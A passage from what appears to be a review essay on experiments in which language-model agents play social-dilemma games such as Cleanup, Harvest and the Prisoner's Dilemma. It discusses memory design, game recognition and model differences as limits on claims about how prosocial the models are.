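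Memory format is a more serious problem for Guo and colleagues' mixed groups. Each agent sees how many apples it ate but not what the others earned. Between trials it keeps the rules it has discovered and a summary of each earlier trial, but it has to cut its own notes down to a short list of lessons. An agent that ate well while others cleaned may conclude that harvesting caused its success and keep that lesson. Showing everyone's returns might have reduced free riding, or increased it if the cleaners had noticed how far behind they were. The models also ran with different reasoning settings, so differences between them aren't due to disposition alone.

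The models may also recognise the games. Guo and colleagues hid the tool rules, but their instructions still called the first game Clean Up. Piche and colleagues removed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and labelled its moves A and B, and ordinary training still led to defection. Familiarity therefore can't explain the defection, though it may explain why the models started out fairly cooperative.

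*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language models could match the overall cooperation rate of human groups, even though the individual models didn't follow the same rules as individual people. Different models also gave different results. Two groups with the same cooperation rate could therefore respond very differently to a newcomer who defects, so groups of language models can't substitute for human groups.

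These problems weaken claims about how prosocial a particular model is. They have less effect on the contrast between Cleanup and Harvest, because the same five models played both games with the same kind of memory and the same reasoning settings. Opus 5.5 kept contributing in Cleanup, where a lone contributor could still benefit, but stopped in Harvest, where the other players took whatever it left.
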